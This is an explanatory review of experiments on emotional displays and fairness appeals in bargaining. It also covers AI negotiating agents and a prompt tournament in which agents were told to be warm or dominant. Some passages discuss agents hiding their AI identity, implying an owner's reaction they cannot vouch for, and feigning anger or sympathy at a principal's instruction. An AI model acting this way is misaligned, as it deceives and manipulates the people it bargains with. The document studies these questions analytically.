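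The effect of anger also varied widely between recipients. People with little power made large concessions (0.88) and people with a lot of power made none (−0.03), although each figure is based on only three results. A buyer who has found an equally good bicycle at the same price, for example, has little reason to care that the seller is annoyed. Participants in Western samples conceded to anger. Eastern samples showed no clear effect, but that estimate is based on only four results.

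*The effects of emotional expressions in negotiation* (Sharma, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from 64 published and unpublished studies. Expressing negative emotions generally led the other side to concede more and trust less. The recipients' inferences about the sender's limit and toughness helped explain the concessions, as did their emotional reactions, which supports the model's claim that both routes matter.

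Concessions are only part of the result, because an angry negotiator can lose the deal. Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) pointed out that participants in several influential studies of anger couldn't reach an impasse. When they let participants walk away, expressions of anger made participants more likely to do so. Bargaining in the phone experiments stopped after six rounds, so students could lower their demands without having to complete a sale.

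Anger can also hurt the person who expresses it after the deal is done. Van Kleef and Côté describe an experiment in which people who had conceded to an angry counterpart later took revenge by secretly assigning that person unappealing tasks. *Beyond negotiated outcomes* (2012) found covert retaliation even among powerful negotiators, who hadn't given in to the anger. Retaliation matters more to a supermarket that still needs deliveries from a supplier whose representative it bullied than to a bicycle seller who may never see the buyer again.

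The effect of expressed emotion also depends on whether the two sides are making a new deal or fighting over an old one. In a dispute, someone who wants a refund can't take their business elsewhere, and each side already thinks the other has behaved badly. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (Rakshit, Hale and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,025 text chats in which one person played a customer who had received the wrong basketball jersey and another played the seller. Overall, 19 percent of the pairs failed to settle. The figure was 33 percent in the quarter of chats where people reported expressing the most frustration, and 6 percent where they reported the least. Frustration may have prevented settlements, or pairs who were getting nowhere may have become frustrated. The pattern fits earlier findings that anger in a dispute provokes retaliation instead of compromise.

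### Faked anger

In *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) distinguished two ways a negotiator can show anger as a tactic. In surface acting, the negotiator puts on an angry face without feeling angry. In deep acting, the negotiator first works up the feeling, for example by remembering an infuriating event, and then shows it.

Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It's Real* describes an experiment by Côté and colleagues in which 140 students played the seller of a used car priced at $3,500. Each watched a 90-second video of a buyer offering $2,400. The actor playing the buyer either showed no emotion, glared and clenched his jaw in obviously faked anger (surface acting), or recalled something that had made him angry and channelled it into the scene (deep acting). Students who saw the deep acting thought the buyer was tougher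 and asked for the lowest price. Those who saw the surface acting trusted him less and asked for more than those who saw no emotion. Côté and colleagues also found that surface acting backfired in a face-to-face negotiation.

This is a test of anger that looks fake. A buyer who could fake anger perfectly might do as well as one who felt it, and a written message has no facial expression to reveal the pretense. Readers can still become suspicious for other reasons, such as anger that comes too early, sounds formulaic or has nothing to do with the offer. People also react differently to suspected fakery. *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* (Hideg and van Kleef, 2017) links their reactions to dialectical thinking, which is roughly a person's tolerance for contradiction.

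Jang and Bottom (2022), in *Tactical Anger in Negotiation*, studied the tactic from the perspective of the person using it. They noted that in a review of 142 earlier studies, 85 percent had used a program or an actor to display the emotion, and only 6 percent had tied payments directly to the bargaining outcome. A student participating for course credit loses very little by conceding to stop the angry messages.

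In their own experiment, pairs of people negotiated by instant message over a software contract, with every 1,000 points worth a dollar. Some buyers were told to express anger and others to stay neutral, with a bonus of up to 2,500 points if the seller perceived the assigned emotion. Anger brought no measurable gain, as the two groups of buyers differed by about 37 points, or four cents. Eleven of the 37 buyers in the anger group earned no bonus, compared with three of the 28 in the neutral group, which suggests that many couldn't or wouldn't express anger.

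After agreeing, the sellers decided in private how much effort to put into the work. Those who perceived more anger thought the buyer less well-meaning, and those who thought so invested less. This is weaker evidence of cause because the link appears only in the sellers' and outside raters' judgements of how angry the buyer was, and a comparison of the two randomly assigned groups didn't establish it. The experiment also doesn't refute the earlier findings on concessions. With 66 usable pairs and buyers who often ignored the instruction, it could easily have missed an effect as small as the average that Wang and colleagues report.

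Campagna and colleagues also found little tactical benefit from faked anger across the four studies in *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* (2016). They did find a lasting disadvantage, which they call blowback, in which the damage spreads to how the deal is carried out and to later dealings.

People also dislike faking anger. Jang and Bottom had 125 students choose repeatedly between hypothetical negotiations that differed in the points on offer and in the messages sent and received. From these choices they estimated that avoiding sending an angry message was worth about 26,800 points to a student, compared with 15,000 for the best settlement on offer. *An Angry Face and a Guilty Conscience* reports three studies in which people who faked anger felt guilty about it. This reluctance probably limits how much false anger human negotiators encounter. It would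 not limit an agent in the same way, because the principal can order angry messages without writing them or watching anyone react.

Jang and Bottom asked 110 adults about a negotiation they remembered, and people most often admitted faking pleasant emotions. On a scale from 1 to 7, their ratings averaged 3.7 for faking calm and relaxed feelings, 2.9 for enthusiasm and 1.8 for anger. Experiments on anger may therefore be less relevant to everyday bargaining than experiments on friendliness.

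### Cheerfulness and pleading

In the phone experiments, happiness was a poor tactic because students inferred that a happy buyer would settle for less and held out for more. Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2006, in three experiments on emotions that negotiators display deliberately. In a face-to-face dispute, negotiators who displayed positive emotion were more likely to reach a contract that included future business between the two sides. People were also more likely to accept a manager's take-it-or-leave-it offer when the manager's manner was positive than when it was negative. In a bargain over a fixed sum, people made more extreme demands of a negotiator who displayed negative emotion.

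Steinel, Van Kleef and Harinck (2008) suggested that the contradiction depends on what the emotion is about. A speaker who says "I'm happy with your offer" reveals something about their limit that the listener can exploit, while "You're a pleasure to deal with" may make the listener friendlier without revealing anything about the limit. They found that people conceded more to anger than to happiness when the emotion was about the offer, and the reverse when it was about the person. A seller applying this would be friendly to the buyer but unenthusiastic about the buyer's $50 offer. This may also be why gushing about an item can backfire for buyers on eBay, since it suggests that they would pay more.

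Sadness, worry and disappointment influence the other side mostly by arousing sympathy or guilt. Van Kleef and Côté call them supplication emotions, because displaying them amounts to a call for help. Disappointment and worry can win concessions, but the recipient needs some reason to care. In one set of negotiation studies, sadness aroused compassion only under conditions such as a cooperative relationship or an expectation of meeting again. In another, people felt guiltier about disappointing a member of their own group than an outsider.

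A plea can also reveal too much. If the buyer writes that he desperately needs the bicycle to get to work, the seller may sympathize and come down to $55, or she may reason that a desperate buyer will pay $75. "I only have $50 until payday" arouses the same sympathy, if she believes it, without suggesting that he would pay more. Expressing guilt or regret carries a similar risk. Van Kleef and Côté report that when a counterpart apologized for asking too much, people took the apology as a sign that the counterpart had already claimed more than a fair share. They liked the counterpart better but conceded less.

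### Understanding the other side or feeling for it

Galinsky and colleagues compared perspective-taking with empathy in a negotiation over a service station. The buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so they could not reach a deal on price alone. But the seller wanted money for a sailing trip and a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers. A lower price and a promise of work would suit them both, if they found that deal.

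Seventy-six pairs of business students took part in the version that tested instructions. Pairs found a workable deal 76 percent of the time when the buyer was told to imagine what the seller was thinking (perspective-taking), 54 percent when the buyer was told to imagine what the seller was feeling (empathy), and 39 percent when the buyer was told to concentrate on their own role (the control condition). Perspective-taking clearly beat the control, but its advantage over empathy could have been chance, as could empathy's advantage over the control. On a scale from 1 to 7, sellers' satisfaction with how the buyer had treated them averaged 6.3 with an empathising buyer, 5.7 with a perspective-taker and 5.0 in the control condition.

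In another experiment, recruiters and job candidates bargained over eight issues, including some on which they could trade concessions. Only the recruiters received the special instructions.

| Recruiter's instruction | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on your own role | 5,515 | 5,446 |
| Imagine what the candidate is thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 |
| Imagine what it feels like to be the candidate | 5,092 | 6,619 |

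Perspective-taking left both sides better off than in the control condition. Empathy also created some value, but it went to the candidate. The candidates' gain was statistically reliable, but the recruiters' loss wasn't. Recruiters who felt for the candidate may have given away more than they needed to.

The instructions changed what people thought about, but Galinsky and colleagues didn't vary the words they spoke. The sellers' satisfaction suggests that the buyers' empathy showed somehow, perhaps in their questions or tone. But the experiments don't establish what effect a sentence such as "I understand how hard this is for you" has when the writer feels no empathy. Tactical empathy assumes that a negotiator can have the profit that comes with understanding and the goodwill that comes with sympathy, without the generosity. These results make that assumption look reasonable, but they don't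 test it. Galinsky and colleagues suggest that a negotiator would do best by taking the perspective of someone who already feels empathy towards them. That would favour a negotiator who can read the other side well and arouse its pity.

They also thought empathy might work better in other settings, such as disputes between angry people who want someone to listen. Gilin, Maddux and colleagues (2013), in *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, then ran four studies to test whether the more useful skill depends on the task. In the jersey disputes, more compassionate chats tended to have less frustration, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and calmer people may find it easier to be kind.

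### When the sender is a machine

The students in the phone experiments were actually bargaining with a program, so a program's written anger can influence people who think a person wrote it. It is harder to say whether the anger still works once people know a program wrote it.

De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch tested this in 2011 with a similar negotiation over the sale of phones. They told participants that they were negotiating with a computer agent, which displayed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in text or on the face of an animated character. People again conceded more to the angry agent than to the happy one, and text worked about as well as the face.

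In 2015 the same researchers published a more direct comparison. Participants negotiated with an animated character and believed either that a person was controlling it or that a program was. They conceded much more to an angry character than to a neutral one when they believed it was a person, but the anger made almost no difference when they believed it was a program. In a separate game, where each player could cooperate with or exploit the other, a character's smiles and frowns still influenced people who thought it was a program, but less than they influenced people who thought it was human.

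These findings may be compatible. The earlier result rests mainly on the difference between anger and happiness, some of which may come from people demanding more from a happy agent. Comparing anger with no emotion is the stricter test of whether showing anger helps, and the machine did badly in that comparison. However, both experiments used scripted characters, which couldn't fit their anger to the conversation as a language model can.

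Experiments with language models suggest that disclosure also weakens displays of sympathy. In a 2024 study by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, people described difficult situations and received replies. Replies written by AI made them feel more heard than replies written by humans, but they felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI. The study separates the effect of a reply's quality from the effect of knowing who wrote it. It didn't involve negotiation, though, and people who feel heard won't necessarily pay more.

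Dvorak, Stumpf, Fehrler and Fischbacher studied bargaining and related games with 3,552 participants, some of whom faced ChatGPT making decisions for another person, who received the money as a principal would. Participants were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding, but not when they were unsure whether they faced a person or the program. These results suggest that an agent that identifies itself may start from a worse position than a person making the same offer, and that its principal has a financial reason to leave its identity unclear. The experiment didn't vary emotional wording, so it doesn't show whether a kind message would have restored participants' generosity.

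The EASI model helps explain why disclosing that an agent is a program might matter. If an agent selling the bicycle writes "I'm really upset by $50", a buyer who knows it is a program may doubt that the words reflect the seller's limit, and he has little reason to feel guilty about upsetting software. The agent could instead write "the owner was upset when she saw your offer". The owner is a person who could have a limit and hurt feelings, so the message could influence the buyer by both routes, although he cannot check whether she has even seen his offer.

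## What it means to use fairness or empathy instrumentally

The bicycle's seller may propose $60 because she wants the buyer to gain as much as she does, or because she expects him to refuse anything worse. In *If it walks like fairness, and quacks like fairness* (2009), van Dijk, Leliveld and van Beest distinguish true fairness, a concern with the other side's outcome, from instrumental fairness, the use of fairness to maximise one's own outcome.

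An offer close to half in the ultimatum game isn't enough to show whether a negotiator values fairness or is using it instrumentally, because it is also the most profitable offer. Researchers test this by removing the financial advantage of fairness and seeing who still acts fairly.

The most direct way to do this is to take away the responder's right to refuse, which turns the ultimatum game into the dictator game. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in *Other-Regarding Preferences*, describe a comparison of the two games that Forsythe and colleagues published in 1994. Without the right to refuse, the most common offer fell from half the money to nothing. Some dictators still gave half, which fear of refusal can't explain, but they may have wanted to look decent in front of the researchers. When economists ran a dictator game in which even they couldn't tell who had given what, selfish offers became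 more common.

### Offers that only look equal

In a dictator game, the responder can't refuse the offer, so the dictator isn't really bargaining. A less drastic way to test whether proposers use fairness instrumentally is to let the responder refuse but tell only the proposer what the stakes are, so that an unequal offer can look equal.

Suppose two players divide 100 chips, and each chip is worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder. An even split gives the proposer $15 and the responder $5. They would each earn $7.50 if the responder got 75 chips. A responder who doesn't know what the chips are worth to the proposer will probably think 50 chips is a fair offer.

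In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) ran an ultimatum game with chips that were worth more to one player than the other, and varied who knew the chips' values. *Norm Manipulation, Norm Evasion* (Bicchieri and Chavez, 2013) reports that when only the proposers knew their chips were worth more, they offered about half the chips on average, and responders seldom refused. When both players knew, proposers offered slightly more than half the chips, but this was still only about a quarter of the money, and responders refused roughly half the time.

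Some proposers who offered half the chips probably believed that equal chips were fair. They offered almost as little when the responder could tell that equal chips meant unequal money, and many earned nothing because the responder refused. A proposer trying only to maximize earnings would have offered more. Kagel and colleagues describe the offers as reflecting a self-serving definition of fairness. Responders also cared about intentions. They were more likely to refuse an unequal division of the money when the proposer had clearly intended it than when a comparable division was clearly unintentional.

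Bicchieri and Chavez separated honest bias from trickery by asking people what they believed. Their 64 participants played ultimatum games over $10. The proposer could offer $5, offer $2, or let a coin toss decide between those two offers. In some games the responder didn't know the coin was an option, or couldn't tell whether the proposer had used it. Before each game, both players answered questions about which choices were fair and which ones other people would think fair.

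Some proposers chose an uneven option that favored them, thought it fair, and wrongly believed that responders would agree. Bicchieri and Chavez call this norm manipulation. When proposers could hide what they had done, however, they made uneven offers in their own favor that they considered unfair, which Bicchieri and Chavez call norm evasion. Depending on the game, between 4 and 16 of the 32 proposers chose to keep $8. All of them played the games in the same order, so practice may account for some of the difference between games.

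The stakes are also hidden in the bicycle sale, since neither side knows the other's limit. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, set up a similar market with 374 participants. An item was worth either 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller either 10 or 30, and the buyer made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A buyer who values the item at 90 has to offer 50 to share the gain equally with a seller whose cost is 10. But if the seller doesn't know the buyer's value, the buyer can offer 40, as a fair buyer who values the item at 70 would, and gain 50 while the seller gains 30.

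Buyers with high values made lower offers when sellers couldn't see those values, and sellers accepted them. In the last ten of the thirty rounds, the average gap in the buyers' favour was 10 percent of the surplus when both sides knew each other's figures, about 20 percent when one side was uninformed, and 25 percent when neither side knew the other's figure. Sales were about equally frequent in all three cases. Sellers were also more willing to accept a lopsided offer from a buyer who couldn't have known it was lopsided.

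Most of these experiments studied offers alone. *Being Fair or Appearing Fair* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1995) also studied claims of fairness. In its two experiments, proposers made seemingly fair offers only when responders knew how much money there was to divide, or when a third party labelled the offers as fair or unfair. Responders reacted to the size of the offer and the third party's label, but ignored proposers' claims of fairness. This is roughly what cheap talk theory predicts, since anyone can call their own offer fair. An appeal backed by a reason the other side can check, such as new tyres, might work better.

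### People who stop and people who don't

When the average offer falls, everyone may have become slightly less fair, or some people may have abandoned fairness while others did not change. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004) tested these explanations in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* by classifying people before they bargained.

Each participant made nine choices about how many points they and a stranger would get. In one, the options were 500 points each, 560 for themselves and 300 for the stranger, or 500 for themselves and 100 for the stranger. People who consistently picked the equal option were classed as prosocials. Those who consistently picked the most for themselves, or the biggest lead over the stranger, were classed as proselfs.

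In the first experiment, students at Maastricht University proposed how to divide 100 chips that were worth twice as much to them as to the responder. An equal split of the money would have given the responder about 67 chips. Half the students learned that the responder knew about the difference in value, and the other half learned that the responder didn't.

In the second, at Leiden University, the chips were worth the same to both players, and both knew it. The researchers instead varied the effect of a refusal, which either left both players with nothing, as usual, or reduced what each of them got by only 10 percent.

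| Situation | Average offer by prosocials (chips) | Average offer by proselfs (chips) |
|---|---|---|
| Responder knows what the chips are worth | 59 | 58 |
| Responder doesn't know | 56 | 43 |
| Refusal leaves both with nothing | 48 | 46 |
| Refusal costs each player 10 percent | 45 | 32 |

The prosocials' small declines could be due to chance. Proselfs offered about as much as prosocials when an unfair offer was risky, and much less when it wasn't. In the last case, a proself who offers 32 chips keeps 68 if the responder accepts and 61 if the responder refuses. Either way, the proself ends up with more than the 50 left after offering half.

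The Leiden participants also reported their expectations and goals. When refusals were weak, proselfs thought the responder would be dissatisfied with their offer and might well refuse it, but they made it anyway. They rated earning as much as possible about equally important in both versions of the game. Their fairness varied with its usefulness while their goal stayed about the same, as one would expect if fairness was a means to that goal.

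These results have some weaknesses. The Maastricht students made their offers in a classroom exercise and learned only afterwards that 15 of them would receive real money. Even the prosocials in that group fell well short of an equal split, so "prosocial" doesn't mean perfectly fair.

Carpenter (2003), in *Is fairness used instrumentally?*, studied the same question through people's expectations of each other. He had 120 students choose one option from each of 24 pairs of payoffs for themselves and another person, and classified 71 of them as egoists. The students also estimated how many others in the room had answered as they had. They then bargained for ten periods, alternating between an ultimatum game and a longer game in which the responder could reject the first offer and propose how to divide a smaller sum.

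Altruistic and cooperative students offered about the same amount whoever they expected to meet. Egoists offered less when they expected to meet other egoists, who could be relied on to accept a lower offer. Carpenter estimates that an egoist who thought hardly anyone shared her preferences offered about nine percentage points more of the money than one who thought everyone did. He measured these expectations rather than assigning them, so egoists with different expectations may also have differed in other ways. His statistical model also explains less than a tenth of the variation in offers.

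Carpenter also found that competitive students, who care most about being ahead, refused a disproportionate share of offers. A person who turns down a low offer because he hates losing to the proposer helps keep offers fair, even if he doesn't care about fairness.

Researchers can also test whether people are fair when fairness costs them money. In *Take it or leave it for something better?*, Nelissen, van Someren and Zeelenberg (2009) told 80 students that somebody had offered them half of €10. Accepting gave the student and the proposer €5 each, while refusing gave the student €7 and the proposer nothing. Fifty-five percent accepted. In a second study with 71 students, raising the reward for refusing from €7 to €9 had no detectable effect on how many accepted. The sums were small, but it is hard to see what these students gained by accepting.

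Pillutla and Murnighan (2003), in *Fairness in Bargaining*, concluded that truly fair behaviour is absent from negotiation, and that self-interest can also explain behaviour that people call just. They could argue that the prosocial students who accepted €5 may have done so to avoid guilt, since they expected to feel guiltier about refusing than those who refused did. But a person who feels guilty about leaving a stranger with nothing already cares what the stranger gets. If avoiding that guilt counts as selfish, then nothing could count as true fairness, and no experiment could test whether it exists.

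### Four senses of instrumental use in an agent

A student who offers 32 chips chose that offer herself, but when an agent writes that $70 is only fair, the reason may lie with the principal who wrote its prompt, the company that trained the model, or the people whose writing the model learned from. Saying that the agent uses fairness instrumentally can therefore mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. In the table, the agent's payoff is what it wins for its principal.

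| Sense | What it means | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The appeal happens to raise the agent's payoff | Many runs of the same sale with and without the appeal, with the offers held fixed |
| Instruction | The principal told the agent to make the appeal | The prompt, and runs without that part of it |
| Training | Training rewarded the agent for appeals that improved its results | What the trainers rewarded, and how the model bargained before and after |
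| Reasoning | The agent chose the appeal because it expected a better result | Whether the agent drops the appeal when it has reason to think the appeal won't work |

If an appeal to fairness or empathy brings in an extra $5, that shows how buyers respond to it, but not what led the agent to include it. Suppose an agent misspells "bicycle", and the buyer takes the seller for an honest amateur and stops haggling. The mistake raised the price, but we wouldn't conclude that the agent made it for that purpose.

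The purpose behind an instruction belongs to the principal, and the agent only needs to understand what to write. A call-centre worker who reads "I'm so sorry to hear that" from a script may never have considered whether the line saves the company money. The principal's purpose may not be financial either, since some sellers just want to seem nice. Reading the prompt isn't quite enough to establish that an instruction such as "be friendly" made a difference, because many models write in a friendly tone without one.

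Training can produce behaviour that looks purposeful without anybody planning it. Suppose a developer has a model sell thousands of imaginary bicycles and rewards it for high prices. If sales that include a sympathetic sentence tend to end at higher prices, training makes such sentences more likely, even if the model doesn't represent the connection between sympathy and price. Similarly, moths evolved to look like bark without knowing they were hiding, because birds ate the ones that were easier to see.

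A model may have learned to express sympathy in a sale for reasons other than that sympathy helped it bargain. Developers also train models to be polite and considerate in ordinary conversation, where there is no price to negotiate, and a model may carry that manner into a sale. Rewards for bargaining well can also reinforce sympathy that merely accompanied a good tactic. If sympathetic messages in the imaginary sales also tended to hold firm on price, the firmness may have earned the reward, and the sympathy may have been reinforced along with it.

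The reasoning sense is closest to what people mean when they call a person manipulative. The most direct evidence would be private reasoning such as "he seems soft-hearted, so mention the tyres and call $70 fair". However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined the message, and a model that writes no reasoning may still have weighed the effect of its words.

To help tell whether an agent uses fairness instrumentally, a researcher can change whether fairness benefits it, as van Dijk and colleagues did with proself participants. For example, the researcher could tell the agent that the buyer is a simple program that reads only numbers. An agent that appeals to fairness to influence the price would then have no reason to do so, while one that does it from habit would probably continue.

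Even this test isn't decisive, because a habit can depend on the situation. If the model's training included negotiations with programs that read only numbers, it may have learned to leave out sympathy with them, without reasoning during the negotiation that sympathy wouldn't help. An unfamiliar situation is a better test because the model is unlikely to have a habit for it. For example, the buyer might announce that he will lower his bid by a dollar each time the seller mentions fairness.

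An agent can also choose an appeal as a means to an end and be wrong about whether it will work. A proposer who claimed to be fair in order to sway Pillutla and Murnighan's responders would have been using fairness instrumentally in the reasoning sense, but the claim would not have moved them.

### Three sentences that are hard to classify

An agent might answer a low bid with "I completely understand, but the lowest I could go is $65" without being told to say that it understands. People often write sentences like this when they turn each other down, and the model learned to continue a negotiation the way people do. Some of those people were softening a refusal to keep a buyer interested, so the phrase may have spread among human sellers because it works. That doesn't show that the agent is using it for the same purpose. If the agent is just as understanding after the sale is over, when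 there is nothing left to win, habit is the simpler explanation, though the phrase might still increase the seller's takings.

A sincere appeal can also serve the seller's interests, as when she really believes that her new tyres justify $70. *When Do Fair Beliefs Influence Bargaining Behavior* describes a repeated ultimatum game in Japan and the United States in which people's beliefs about fairness predicted how they bargained when those beliefs agreed with their own interests. Similarly, the seller may speak up only because she both believes that the tyres entitle her to more and expects that saying so will get her more. If she would have kept the same view about contributions to herself had the buyer supplied the tyres, then her decision to voice her sincere belief is instrumental.

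A researcher can approximate this for an agent by switching the agent's side. The agent that demanded credit for the tyres as a seller now buys a bicycle with new tyres. If it volunteers that the owner deserves something extra for them, it is applying the norm even when that costs it money. If it mentions only the neighbour's $55 sale, it is choosing norms to suit its side. That doesn't prove it is being dishonest, since the students in the motorcycle lawsuit also judged fairness in their own side's favour and seem to have been sincere.

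Whether a speaker has a feeling and whether the speaker expresses it as a tactic are separate questions, for people and for programs. A person can send a condolence card to a distant colleague out of good manners, without feeling grief or wanting anything. A person can also work up real anger and then use it to get a better price, as in the deep acting of the anger experiments. The hardest sentence to classify is "I know how difficult it is to get to work without a bicycle", because it comes from a system that may feel nothing. Even if the system does feel nothing, that alone doesn't make the sentence a tactic.

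The claim to know in that sentence is easier to check than the feeling. Suppose the buyer has mentioned that his new job starts on Monday. An agent that offers him a pickup on Sunday has used what he said. So has an agent that decides he is desperate and holds out for $75. Both understood his situation in the sense of perspective-taking, but only the first helped him. An agent that expresses understanding and then suggests a pickup on Wednesday either hasn't understood or hasn't used what it understood.

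### Is every emotional display by a machine insincere?

Some people would cut all this short. In their view a machine can't be sorry, so when it writes that it is sorry it must be faking. The argument can be set out like this:

1. An emotional display presents the speaker as having a certain feeling.
2. A speaker who presents a feeling without having it is insincere.
3. Language models have no feelings.
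4. Therefore every emotional display by a language model is insincere.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to avoid it has to find fault with at least one of them.

The first premise is true by definition if "emotional display" means words that present the speaker as feeling something. But many sentences with emotional words don't do this. "Happy to hold it until Friday" means that the seller is willing to hold it, and "Sorry, it's sold" is a polite way of saying that it's sold. A defender of the argument can reasonably set these aside and keep to sentences such as "your offer really hurt me", which a reader would take as a report of a feeling. The argument then no longer covers much of what agents write. It never covered fairness appeals, since "$70 is fair" presents a judgement about a price, not a feeling.

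The second premise seems too strong. A parrot that has learned to say "I love you" doesn't love anyone, but it isn't insincere, because it isn't trying to convey anything about itself. People can also be wrong about their own feelings. A man may apologise believing he is sorry, then realise a week later that he was only embarrassed. He was sincere even though he lacked the feeling he expressed. Insincerity seems to require that the speaker knows the feeling is missing, or at least doesn't care whether it is there.

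If the premise changes to "a speaker who presents a feeling that it knows it lacks is insincere", the argument must also show that the model has something that deserves to be called knowledge that it lacks the feeling, and that it writes the display regardless. A model might tell one user that it has no emotions and tell another that a bid of $50 upset it. In a person, that would be strong evidence of insincerity, but in a model it could also come from two patterns of text that the model learned separately and that different prompts bring out.

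Insincerity is easier to identify in an agent's principal than in the model itself. If a company's prompt tells the agent to write that low offers break its heart, somebody at the company knows, or ought to know, that the claim is false. That person is misleading the buyer through the agent, whatever goes on inside the model. A principal who asks only for "a warm tone" is harder to judge, because they may never have imagined that the agent would write such a sentence.

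The best support for the third premise is that an agent's emotional language depends very little on anything that happens to it. Given the same bid of $50, the same model can write a furious reply or a delighted one, depending on a line in its prompt. It also learned to describe feelings from people who had them, so it would probably describe them fluently whether or not it had any. Its words are therefore poor evidence that it feels something, but this doesn't show that it feels nothing, and theories of consciousness disagree about whether feeling requires a body or a particular kind of processing.

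Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model. They can find patterns of activity in language models that correspond to concepts such as anger or fear, and can change what a model writes by strengthening or weakening them. Such a pattern might be only knowledge about emotions. A novelist needs to represent a murderer's rage to write the murderer's lines, but can do so while calm. The evidence would be stronger if the pattern behaved as an emotion does in a person, arising in response to an insulting bid without any instruction and affecting what the agent offers as well as its wording.

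The conclusion depends on what "feelings" means in the third premise. If it means internal states that serve some of the functions that emotions serve in people, the premise is a claim about particular models and could be false for some of them. If it means felt experience, there is no accepted test, and the evidence doesn't justify confidence either way. The word "every" is hard to defend under either meaning.

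Giving up the third premise wouldn't make agents sincere, either, because a display is sincere only if it matches what the agent feels. Suppose a model has states that resemble emotions and is in something like a calm state when the bid of $50 arrives. Following its prompt to show anger at low bids, it writes that the offer is an insult. If the model can tell that it isn't angry, it is faking in much the same way as the actor who glared at the camera over the price of a used car.

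## Agents instructed to be warm or to plead hardship

A line in the prompt is enough to make a negotiating agent thank the buyer, ask about his new job or mention a run of bad luck. Two experiments let people write such instructions and recorded how their agents did against each other. One was a competition at MIT, and the other was a market in an AI company's office.

### A tournament of prompts

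In February 2025, Vaccaro and colleagues held an online competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, and they published the results in PNAS in 2026. Of the 278 participants, about a quarter were from the United States, and 31 percent said they had considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Participants knew that agents would be judged on the value they claimed, the value they created jointly, the impression they left on the other side and the number of messages they needed.

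In a preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. People then saw how their agents had done, and 197 submitted a prompt for the final round. That round had three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Every finalist met every other in both roles, so each agent negotiated 392 times per scenario. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

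The chair sale was much like the bicycle sale. A furniture store would buy the seller's chair for $40 and sell the buyer a similar one for $120, so the surplus was $80. The two contracts covered several issues, and agents could earn up to 3,500 points by trading concessions. An agent that failed to reach a deal got nothing in the chair sale and 500 points in a contract negotiation.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. To limit the influence of the model's default behavior, the researchers began every prompt with an instruction to forget everything about negotiation and follow only the entrant's advice.

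They then had a larger model, GPT-4.5, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for how strongly it emphasised warmth and, separately, dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and sociable, with empathy for the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm and advancing one's own interests, for example with ambitious opening offers. One researcher scored a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with the model (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement). The scores measure what entrants asked for, which isn't always what their agents wrote.

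### More deals, on slightly worse terms

For each scenario, Vaccaro and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts an agent's result from its two scores. For the rental contract, the equation was

points = 1,652 + 4.52 × warmth − 0.33 × dominance.

The dominance figure is too small to distinguish from zero, but the warmth figure isn't. Between two agents with the same dominance score, one that scores 50 points higher on warmth earns about 226 more points per negotiation. When the researchers fitted the equation only to negotiations that ended in a deal, the warmth figure became −1.79, so the warmer agent earned about 90 fewer points. The other scenarios followed the same pattern.

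| Scenario | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Difference with 50 more points of warmth, all negotiations | Same difference, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | 68% | +$3 | −$1 |
| Employment contract | 69% | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | +226 points | −90 points |

The $1 loss on the chair could be chance. The other differences are statistically reliable.

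An agent can earn fewer points per deal and still earn more overall, because it scores far less when it fails to reach a deal. In a hypothetical example with numbers chosen to fit the estimates, two agents each negotiate 100 rental contracts and get 500 points whenever they fail to agree. The cold agent makes 57 deals worth an average of 2,765 points, so it averages 1,791 points over all 100 negotiations. The warm agent makes 70 deals worth an average of 2,675 points, which is 90 fewer per deal, but it averages about 2,023 points overall.

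Warm agents may have averaged less per deal because they made larger concessions, or because they closed difficult negotiations that colder agents abandoned. Comparing only completed deals can't separate these explanations. Suppose the warm agent got the same terms as the cold one in the 57 negotiations that both could close. If its 13 extra deals averaged about 2,280 points, its overall average would fall to 2,675. Those extra deals would be worse than the rest but far better than 500 points.

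Warmth also benefited the other side, and by more than it benefited the warm negotiator. When the researchers added the counterpart's scores to the equation, negotiators in the rental negotiation gained about 325 points when their counterpart scored 50 points higher on warmth, compared with 228 when they scored 50 points higher themselves. In the table sale, the gains were $13.50 and $6. Both sides gain when a sale goes through, but the warmer side tends to gain less. A principal who cares only about its own outcome therefore has less reason to ask for warmth than the total benefit would suggest.

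Dominance had no clear effect on the chance of a deal in any scenario. Among completed deals, more dominant agents earned more in the chair and employment negotiations. The researchers found little sign that warmth worked differently in dominant agents. On these estimates, an entrant could instruct an agent to be both warm and dominant and get most of the benefit of each.

These effects are modest in any one negotiation. The two scores together explain about 1 percent of the variation in rental results, and less in the price negotiations. The effects matter more over hundreds of negotiations. Agents' average rental scores had a standard deviation of 208 points, so a gap of 226 points between agents is large. The entrants didn't foresee this. The 157 people who submitted prompts in both rounds made their second prompts less warm and more dominant on average.

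### Thanks and questions

Vaccaro and colleagues also counted features of the agents' language. In every 20 messages, an agent with 50 more points of warmth expressed thanks about three more times and asked roughly four more questions. Its tone was more positive and its messages were two or three words longer. Hardly any agents apologised, however warm their prompts were.

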